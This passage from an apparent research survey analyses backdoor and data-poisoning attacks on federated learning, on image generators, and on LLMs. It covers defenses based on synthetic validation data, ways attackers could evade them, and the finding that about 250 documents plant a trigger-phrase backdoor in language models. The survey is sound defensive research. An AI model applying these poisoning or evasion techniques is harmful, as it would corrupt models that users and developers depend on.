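where $L_c$ rewards correct answers on clean data and $L_b$ rewards the attacker's answer on triggered data. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_b$ set the importance of each goal. Alharbi and colleagues say that the two goals pull the model in different directions and leave it less certain even about clean images. In the scores they plot for individual clients, backdoored models do tend to have higher entropy than honest ones.

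The goals may not conflict much. An image of a clean truck and one of a truck with a trigger are different inputs, and a large network can learn a different label for each. The conflict is probably stronger when the trigger is faint or covers much of the client's data. In these experiments, malicious clients put triggers on half their data, which left fewer clean images and could by itself raise entropy. An attacker who altered fewer images might get a more ordinary score but a weaker backdoor.

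Alharbi and colleagues tested three recent backdoor attacks. A3FL keeps adjusting its trigger to the global model so that later training doesn't erase the backdoor. F3BA flips the signs of a few weights that matter little to normal performance. In CerP, malicious clients keep their models close to honest ones but make their updates differ from one another, which helps them avoid defenses that look for clusters.

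With α = 0.9, SD-CSFL had lower attack success than the other defenses on both CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs. The tests on the bird photographs covered only A3FL and F3BA. Attack success stayed low under F3BA and CerP even when 60% of clients were malicious. The abstract reports an 80% reduction in backdoor success.

The defense was weaker when client data were more uneven. The next table gives Alharbi and colleagues' results for A3FL on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. The last column applies the earlier calculation for SD-CSFL's acceptance rule, assuming that every backdoored model has higher entropy than every honest one.

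| Malicious clients | Accuracy | Attack success | Malicious share of accepted clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 60% | below 20% | 0% |
| 40% | above 50% | up to 40% | 25% |
| 60% | above 40% | about 60% | 75% |

Attack success rises with the calculated share of accepted models that carry a backdoor, so the weak point here may be the acceptance rule rather than the entropy score. But the calculation doesn't fit the results for F3BA and CerP at α = 0.9. It gives a share of three quarters, which should have made attack success high. Either many backdoored models had lower entropy than honest ones, contrary to the explanation, or the experiments used a different acceptance rule from the published one.

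Alharbi and colleagues report that SD-CSFL rejected every malicious client at α = 0.5 with 40% of clients malicious, but they don't say which attack this result is for. If it was A3FL, no backdoored update should have entered the global model, yet attack success reached 40%. The trigger itself might explain this, since attackers can optimize a pattern until it fools a model that never trained on it. The near-zero attack success in the run without attackers would rule this out only if that run used an equally optimized trigger.

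### Could an attacker keep its entropy normal?

None of the attacks that Alharbi and colleagues call "strong adaptive methods" adapts to SD-CSFL's score. A3FL adapts to the global model, and CerP adapts to defenses that compare updates. So the experiments don't show whether an attacker could plant a backdoor while keeping the entropy on the synthetic images normal.

It seems possible in principle for an attacker to train a backdoored model to keep its entropy ordinary, since entropy is a measurable property of the model's predictions. Alharbi and colleagues have published their synthetic datasets, so if a server used them, the attacker could calculate its own score exactly. It wouldn't know the other clients' scores, which determine the accepted range, but training a model honestly would give it a rough idea of them. The extra training goal might weaken the backdoor, and only an experiment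 can show by how much.

An accuracy test asks even less of the attacker, because a backdoor attack already tries to preserve clean accuracy.

### How much secrecy helps

Keeping the server's images secret gives limited protection if they come from a public pretrained model. An attacker who knows the class names can generate similar images and use them to estimate the server's score. The images needn't be identical to the server's because the score is an average. If the entropy of a model's predictions has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images, for example, its average over 1,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.016. The estimate will be close to the real score if the attacker's images come from roughly the same distribution as the server's. The server could make the estimate less accurate with unusual prompts or styles, but only if they change how models respond.

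Training a new generator every round doesn't necessarily hide much more from attackers. Zafar and colleagues assume that attackers know the defense and can cooperate, and any client in the round could train a similar generator from the global model. The server's random choices remain secret, but they would protect the server better if separate training runs produced generators that tested models in very different ways.

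A generator trained on private data reveals less to attackers. In GuardFed, for example, clients never see the server's real sample or the copula it fits to that sample. However, validation data work best when they resemble the clients' data, so malicious clients can use their own clean examples to estimate how their models will score. Secrecy makes the peculiarities of a validation set harder to exploit, but it doesn't help against a model that behaves normally on all ordinary inputs.

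### FLTrust's adaptive attack

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker who knows everything about the training, including the server's update and every honest client's update. The attacker searches for updates that push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take. With 20% malicious clients and a representative root dataset, FLTrust's error was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of FedAvg without an attack. On evenly divided MNIST, its error was still 4% with 60% malicious clients. On the phone-sensor data, FLTrust matched unattacked FedAvg with up to 40% malicious clients.

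This attack is designed to raise the overall error, not to plant a backdoor. The separate backdoor test used updates 100 times their normal length on most datasets, an advantage that FLTrust removes. An attacker who knew the defense would focus on the update's direction instead, so low attack success in that test is weak evidence that FLTrust would stop an adaptive backdoor.

The attacker's search also failed to find the most damaging updates. When 60% of the root examples came from one class, the adaptive attacker, despite having full knowledge, raised the error on evenly divided MNIST to only 12%, while an older attack designed for Krum raised it to 89%. Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack is at least as strong as existing ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist.

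*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) argues that attackers can exploit FLTrust because it uses a fixed similarity measure and makes its decisions separately in each round. They might change the size, direction and timing of their updates as training proceeds. The attack by Cao and colleagues optimizes each round separately, so it doesn't test FLTrust against an attacker who plans several rounds ahead.

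Defenses that use synthetic data have mostly faced easier tests. Mai and colleagues describe a combination of sign flipping and label flipping as a "comprehensive and realistic assessment", but neither attack accounts for the server's filter. Zafar and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker knowledge that two of their attacks, random noise and sign flipping, don't use. FedFG's experiments, in which malicious clients also tampered with their generators, come closer to testing an attacker who knows the defense, but reversing an update's sign is not an attempt to pass the accuracy and outlier tests.

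Some generative defenses are built specifically for backdoors. *Towards Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* shows that backdoor attackers can imitate honest updates to evade detectors that inspect updates. It proposes ARMOR, a GAN-based detector, and reports that ARMOR outperforms competing methods on a real-world dataset.

### Attackers with their own generators

Generative models can help attackers imitate honest clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, studied an attacker who takes over a few real clients and trains a diffusion model on their data. The generated images serve as data for a much larger number of fake clients. The attacker uses these images to estimate what honest updates look like, then creates malicious updates that exploit the server's aggregation rule.

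The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the server used the coordinate-wise median and 20% of clients were malicious. There were 1,000 real clients before the attack. The costs are based on the assumptions that a hijacked device costs one dollar and that only one device in 100 has the application and real data.

| Attacker's clients | Highest accuracy during training | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
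| 251 fake, without data | 32.8% | $251 |
| 1 real and 249 fake, with generated data | 13.3% | $250 |
| 5 real and 244 fake, with generated data | 11.5% | $500 |
| 200 real | 10.6% | $20,000 |

An attack using poor generated data was nearly as damaging as one with 200 real clients. With one compromised client, the attacker had a single picture of an airplane, which the diffusion model mostly reproduced with added noise, and no pictures for three of the ten classes.

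These results don't show that the attack would pass a validation test. Mozaffari and colleagues studied attacks that ruin overall accuracy, which validation data are best at revealing, and the aggregation rules they describe use no data on the server. They do show that an attacker needs very little real data to make useful substitutes. An attacker could also use such images to help predict its validation score when no public generator covers the task.

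*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make the poisoned training data. Malicious clients generate subtly altered images that keep their original labels, then train on them in the normal way. In the paper's plots, the resulting updates lie among the honest ones and are about as spread out, whereas an earlier GAN-based attack produced updates that were suspiciously similar to one another. Eight detection methods that look for anomalies in updates or models largely failed to identify the new attack.

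The harm was modest compared with cruder attacks that reduce accuracy to about 10%. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data with 30% malicious clients, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 66.3%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 53.4% to 37.2%. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy therefore seems to have to accept a weaker attack to avoid detection. This matters less to a backdoor attacker, who doesn't want ordinary accuracy to fall.

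PCDM is an argument for testing models on data rather than relying only on comparing updates. Sun and colleagues tested eleven defenses, but none scored clients on data held by the server, so it is unclear how well this would work. A seven-point drop in the global model doesn't show how much worse each poisoned model was, and honest clients with uneven data can also differ by several points.

### What an adequate test would contain

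A convincing test would give the attacker the generator, the prompts, and the scoring and acceptance rules. The attacker would then try to plant a backdoor while passing the filter. Giving the attacker the server's exact images in one run and only similar images in another would show how much the defense depends on keeping the exact images secret.

Researchers would also have to check that the attack is strong enough to work against FedAvg and do at least as much damage as attacks that ignore the defense. They should vary the share of triggered images and include attackers who behave honestly in early rounds, since either choice may give attackers more ordinary scores. They also need to test several levels of data skew, because SD-CSFL's results changed considerably between α = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

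For each run, researchers should report clean accuracy, attack success, and the true positive and true negative rates together. If the trigger is optimized, they should also test it on a model trained only by honest clients, to distinguish a planted backdoor from a pattern that causes errors in any model.

Evaluations should also run the same attacks against the same defense with a real root dataset of equal size. If the backdoor gets past both versions of the defense, the problem is testing models on clean data, and a better generator won't fix it.

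## Whether the generator itself is poisoned

An attacker who can't fool a clean validation set may be able to tamper with the generator before the server uses it. If the server uses a public pretrained model, malicious clients have no part in training the generator, but the defense still depends on the integrity of the model's training data, the model file, and any service that handles the prompts.

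A poisoned generator can influence the server's decisions about clients only if the poison gets into the generator, appears in its output when the server requests ordinary classes, and changes how clients' updates compare with one another. Researchers have studied the first two steps in detail and have shown that poisoned synthetic data can ruin a federated model trained on it. However, no published experiment appears to test a poisoned generator against a defense that uses synthetic data only for validation.

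### Poison in web data

Large image generators learn from captioned pictures on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could tamper with those pictures. Datasets such as LAION-400M list web addresses and captions instead of storing the pictures, so each user downloads them later. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

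An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so the number of pictures that match a particular class matters more than the total. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacked one concept at a time. For example, it altered pictures of dogs so that they still looked like dogs to people but had the features of cats to an image model. After training on enough of these pictures, the model drew cats when asked for dogs. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to attack Stable Diffusion XL successfully, and 50 worked 70 to 80% of the time.

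That experiment started with a finished model and trained it further on 100,000 new pictures, so the poison made up about 0.1% of the new data. When a smaller model was trained from scratch on a million pictures, the attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If the same ratio held for LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures of which 0.104% relate to dragons, an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned pictures. Only about 40 of 40,000 randomly chosen pictures would relate to dragons, so the attacker would have to choose domains by their captions or post new pictures. A model fine-tuned on a small collection is a much easier target.

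Poison aimed at one concept also affects related concepts. With 100 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the chosen concept, 76% on the most closely related ones and 5% on unrelated ones. A server testing models on hundreds of bird species could therefore get wrong pictures for several species from one attack.

Language models can be poisoned too, and a server may use one to write validation text or, as in SD-CSFL, to suggest attributes for image prompts. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

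The amount of poison needed stayed constant here but grew with the amount of clean data in *Nightshade*. A likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so no clean examples counteract the poison, whereas clean pictures of dogs are common. The trigger also limits the danger, since the backdoor won't activate if the server's prompts never contain the phrase.

### Tampered models

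An attacker can also publish a poisoned model and wait for people to download it. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) studied ControlNets, add-ons that guide Stable Diffusion with an outline or a pose. According to the paper, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 1,100 ControlNets, and anyone can upload one with little or no verification. With 10 poisoned examples per 1,000, a logo in the guiding image made the model produce the attacker's explicit picture in 90 to 91% of tests on ImageNet. On celebrity faces, the rate was 64% or 98%, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion.

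Later attacks need less poison or change less of the model. *TooBad* (2026) reports 68.4% success when 0.2% of the training data is poisoned and 93% at 1%, while the earlier methods it tested had no success at either level. *BadBlocks* (2025) plants a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by changing a small subset of its weights. The attack worsened the Fréchet distance, the usual measure of image quality, by 4.3%, compared with 73.4% for an attack on the whole image network.

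A backdoor triggered by a special input, such as Lapid and Dubin's logo, is unlikely to affect a server that writes its own plain prompts. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more relevant attack because it needs no special input. The attacker adds a faint pattern to training pictures of one class, such as golf balls, and leaves the labels correct. The generator then adds the pattern whenever someone asks for a golf ball. A classifier trained on the generated pictures learns to classify anything with the pattern as a golf ball.

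Lu and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and the resulting classifiers had attack success rates of 63 to nearly 100%, depending on the pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave a success rate of only 2.5%, partly because the model blurs fine patterns. After they redesigned the pattern and the training objective, the rate rose to 46.5%, and a simpler pattern reached 63.7%. They made the patterns stronger in these tests than in the generator's training data. The poisoned model's Fréchet distance was about 25, compared with 23 for a clean fine-tuned model, so a check of overall image quality would probably miss the tampering.

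A generator can also produce a trigger more often than the trigger appeared in its training data. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, added a trigger to 10% of a ten-class photo collection and labeled those pictures as garbage trucks. If the classes were equally large, about half of the pictures labeled as garbage trucks would carry the trigger. When prompted for a garbage truck, Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on this collection produced pictures with the trigger 73.4% of the time. Of all its pictures, 54% had the trigger but no garbage truck, and 19.4% had both.

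When only 1% of the data was poisoned, most pictures with the trigger showed the right object. Classifiers trained on these generated pictures had an attack success rate of 0.65%, compared with 87% for classifiers trained directly on the poisoned dataset. A generator can therefore weaken the poison, but not reliably, since the rate was still 48% on another dataset with a different trigger.

### A backdoor that reaches every client

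Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, traced how poisoned synthetic data enters a federated system. Their attacker adds instructions to the server's requests to the pretrained model, without changing the model itself. Bi and Li (2024) suggest in *Securing Federated Learning against Novel and Classic Backdoor Threats* that the attacker could be an outside company that handles the server's access to the model or writes its prompts.

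1. The server asks GPT-4 for text or DALL-E for images and gets 10,000 examples, spread evenly over the classes. The attacker's instructions put a trigger on 20% of the examples in every class but one, and give those examples the label of the remaining class, the target.
2. The server trains an initial model on these examples and sends it to the clients.
3. The clients train it further on their own clean data and return it.
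4. The server averages the clients' models, then trains the result on the synthetic examples again. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for 50 rounds.

In step 4, the global model $G$ learns from both the synthetic labels and the clients' predictions. For an example $x$ with label $y$, and with $\bar g(x)$ for the prediction that combines the clients' outputs, the loss in the main experiments is

$$0.2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(G(x), y\big) + 0.8\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G(x)\,\|\,\bar g(x)\big)$$

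The cross-entropy term CE trains the global model directly on the attacker's labels. The second term measures how far the global model's predictions are from those of the clients' models. Minimizing it also trains the backdoor into the global model, because the clients' models started with that backdoor.

The table gives attack success in percent, first for evenly divided client data, then for skewed data. In the classic attack, a malicious client plants the backdoor. Li and colleagues strengthened this attack by enlarging that client's updates and adding triggered examples to the server's data.

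| Task | Clients | Classic attack | Poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100, ten per round | 4 / 8 | 96 / 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20, eight per round | 7 / 3 | 90 / 82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10, all in every round | 41 / 29 | 94 / 92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5, all in every round | 64 / 20 | 87 / 83 |
| AG News (text) | 10, all in every round | not reported | 76 / 71 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within 3 percentage points of its level without an attack, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

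Defenses that look for unusual clients failed because every client started from the same backdoored model and trained on clean data. No client was unusual, and removing any of them made little difference. Krum, which keeps only the most typical update, left attack success at 79 to 96% on the image tasks. Even if a defense had weakened the backdoor during averaging, the server would have strengthened it again in step 4. Pruning, which is done after training, removes neurons that the clients' clean data rarely activate. It worked better than most defenses but still left attack success at 63 to 85%.

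Li and colleagues also poisoned the data for each of its two uses separately. When the server used poisoned data only to train the initial model, attack success gradually fell to about 10%. When it used poisoned data only in step 4, attack success took about 40 rounds to reach 80%. The backdoor therefore lasts because the server keeps training on the poisoned data, whereas a server that only scores clients never trains on it.

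### Limiting abnormal activations

The revised version of Bi and Li's paper, Bi and Li (2024), *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, proposes a defense that looks inside the global model instead of comparing clients. Triggered inputs often produce unusually large activations, the numbers that a network's neurons pass from one layer to the next. The defense therefore sets an upper limit for each neuron in selected layers. If a layer produces activations $v$ and has limits $z$, the next layer receives

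$$\min(v, z)$$

entry by entry. For example, limits of (1, 1.5, 2) leave the first two entries of (0.4, 1.1, 6) unchanged and reduce the third to 2.

The server has no real data for choosing the limits, so it uses the synthetic data, even though they may be poisoned. If $G_c(x)$ is the original model's output for class $c$ and $\bar G_c(x; Z)$ is its output with the set of limits $Z$, the server minimizes

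$$\sum_{x,c}\big[\bar G_c(x;Z) - G_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|z_l\|_2$$

where $z_l$ holds the limits for layer $l$. The first term keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones, and the second lowers the limits. The server increases λ as long as accuracy on the synthetic data stays within 10 points of the original, and decreases it otherwise.

The first term doesn't use labels, so wrong labels do less harm. But if the synthetic set contains triggered images, this term also rewards preserving the backdoored response to them. The defense then depends on the second term lowering the limits enough to suppress that response.

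All the experiments used images. With poisoned synthetic data, the defense reduced attack success from 82–96% to 2–20% and lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points. When clients used different network architectures, attack success reached 23%. The defense was weaker against backdoors planted by two malicious clients. On evenly divided CIFAR-10, it reduced the success of three such attacks from 97%, 90% and 85% to 29%, 41% and 22%, respectively.

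Bi and Li keep the limits on the server until training ends so that malicious clients can't adapt to them. They didn't test a trigger designed to produce ordinary activations. If the server only scores clients, the method could weaken a backdoor already in the global model, but it wouldn't correct scores from a poisoned validation set.

### Scoring clients with poisoned data

If the server uses the synthetic data only to score clients, poison can't enter the global model directly, but it can change which clients the server accepts. The following examples, first for scoring and then for FLTrust, come from reasoning, not experiments.

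Suppose a validation set has 100 images. In the poisoned version, 20 of them carry a trigger and the label "airplane" but show other objects. Clients A and B are honest, so their models recognize the real objects and are marked wrong on all 20. Client C is malicious and has trained on the same trigger, so its model is marked right on all 20. On clean images, the models from A, B and C score 90%, 80% and 88%.

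| Client | Score on a clean set | Score on the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 90% | 72% |
| B, honest | 80% | 64% |
| C, backdoored | 88% | 90% |
| Mean | 86% | 75% |
| Accepted if above the mean | A and C | C |

The clean set doesn't catch C either, but it keeps A. With the poisoned set, the server uses only the backdoored model.

This attack needs a malicious client that knows the trigger. If C were honest and also scored 88% on clean images, it would score 70% on the poisoned set, and the mean would be 69%. The server would then accept A and C, as it would with clean data. With a fixed threshold of 75%, the server would reject all three, so the poison could stop training even without a malicious client.

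Ignoring the labels, as SD-CSFL does, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose honest models have an average entropy of 0.50 on every image, while a backdoored model averages 0.60 on clean images and 0.05 on triggered ones, where it is very confident. If 20% of the images carry the trigger, the backdoored model's overall average falls to 0.49. The triggered images have moved it into the middle of the range, which SD-CSFL accepts.

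Poison that works well in training may barely affect validation scores. The golf balls generated in Lu and colleagues' attack have correct labels, so honest and backdoored models would both classify them correctly. Swapping classes, as *Nightshade* does, is more harmful. Suppose a generator draws a cat for every image labeled "dog" in a balanced ten-class set. A perfect honest model scores 90%, because it classifies those images as cats. An otherwise perfect model that classifies cats as dogs also scores 90%, because it gets the images labeled "dog" right and those labeled "cat" wrong. On clean data the models would score 100% and 90%, so the poison hides the attack by removing that gap.

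### Training a reference update on poisoned data

FLTrust trains on the server's data, called the root dataset, but uses the result only as a reference for weighting clients. Cao and colleagues mention that the root dataset could be poisoned if, for example, its data is collected from the internet. A pretrained generator's images also come indirectly from the internet.

Suppose a model has two weights, where the first controls the real task and the second controls the response to a trigger. A clean reference update is (1, 0), and a poisoned one is (0.8, 0.6). Honest clients A and B send (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), and malicious client C sends (0, 1). All these updates have length 1, so rescaling does not change them.

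| Reference | Trust in A, B and C | Aggregate of all three | Aggregate without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0) | 0.96, 0.96, 0 | (0.96, 0) | (0.96, 0) |
| Poisoned, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94, 0.60, 0.60 | (0.69, 0.32) | (0.96, 0.06) |

The clean reference excludes C, while the poisoned one gives B and C equal trust. Even without C, the poisoned reference moves the second weight slightly, because it gives more trust to the honest client whose random variation happens to point toward the backdoor. These shifts could add up over many rounds, but Li and colleagues found that a backdoor fades when clients keep training on clean data and nothing reinforces it, so they might not last.

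The risk is greater when the server's own training changes the global model directly. One version of FLTrust applies the server's update when every trust score is zero, and Mai and colleagues' method trains the global model on the server's images after every round. If those images came from a poisoned generator, a backdoor could enter the global model without any malicious client, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

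### Checking the generator

The server could score every client on images from several generators and look for clients that do much better on one generator's images than on the others. In the scoring example, A's score falls from 90% to 72% on the poisoned set, while C's rises from 88% to 90%. A difference in image style alone would be unlikely to cause this pattern.

This works only if the generators don't share the poison. Shan and colleagues note that several versions of Stable Diffusion continue training from earlier ones, so they may share faults. Poisoned images made with one model also worked at least 72% of the time on models with different designs. Two generators trained on the same web images could therefore make the same mistake.

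A separate classifier can find pictures that don't match their labels. Shan and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how often their attack succeeded, and a server could use it to reject pictures of cats labeled as dogs. Checking generated pictures is better than checking the generator's training data. When the researchers filtered training pictures by how well they matched their captions, they caught only 47% of the poison, because the altered dogs still looked like dogs.

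CLIP can itself be poisoned. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports successful attacks with tens to hundreds of poisoned training samples. Some versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP to encode prompts, so CLIP isn't a fully independent check on them. A label check also can't detect a trigger on a correctly labeled picture.

Specialized detectors look for the trigger instead. Pan and colleagues tested three of them on poisoned training sets and on pictures generated by models trained on those sets. All three did better on the generated pictures in every setting, because the trigger appeared more often in them. The chance that a detector ranked a poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one rose from 87% to 99% in one case, but by only 0.1 percentage points in another. This is the closest test of a check on generated data, but it was meant to protect classifiers that train on the data.

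Inspecting a sample by hand would probably have exposed Li and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images per class, poisoning 20% of the other nine classes adds 1,800 mislabeled images to the target class's 1,000 correct ones. About 64% of the images with the target label would then be mislabeled, so a random sample of ten of them would almost certainly include several. The inspector has to sample each class separately, because all the images with the other nine labels would be labeled correctly. Inspection could still miss faint patterns like those of Lu and colleagues.

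Verifying the model file protects against a different attack, in which someone changes the file after the developer publishes it. The server computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the one the developer published. Even a small change to the weights, as in *BadBlocks*, would produce a different hash. But if the developer trained the model on poisoned web data, the hash will still match. Carlini and colleagues recommended the same kind of check for the pictures in web datasets, and six of the ten datasets they studied adopted it. It prevents attackers from replacing pictures later, but not from posting poisoned ones before someone compiles the dataset.

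A file check also can't detect instructions added to the server's prompts, and a server that rents a model through an API has no file to check. The server could control the exact prompts by running the generator on its own machines.

No published work appears to test these checks on validation data for federated learning. They would be easier to apply in SD-CSFL, where the server can inspect one set of images and keep it, than in Zafar and colleagues' method, where the server would have to check new images every round.
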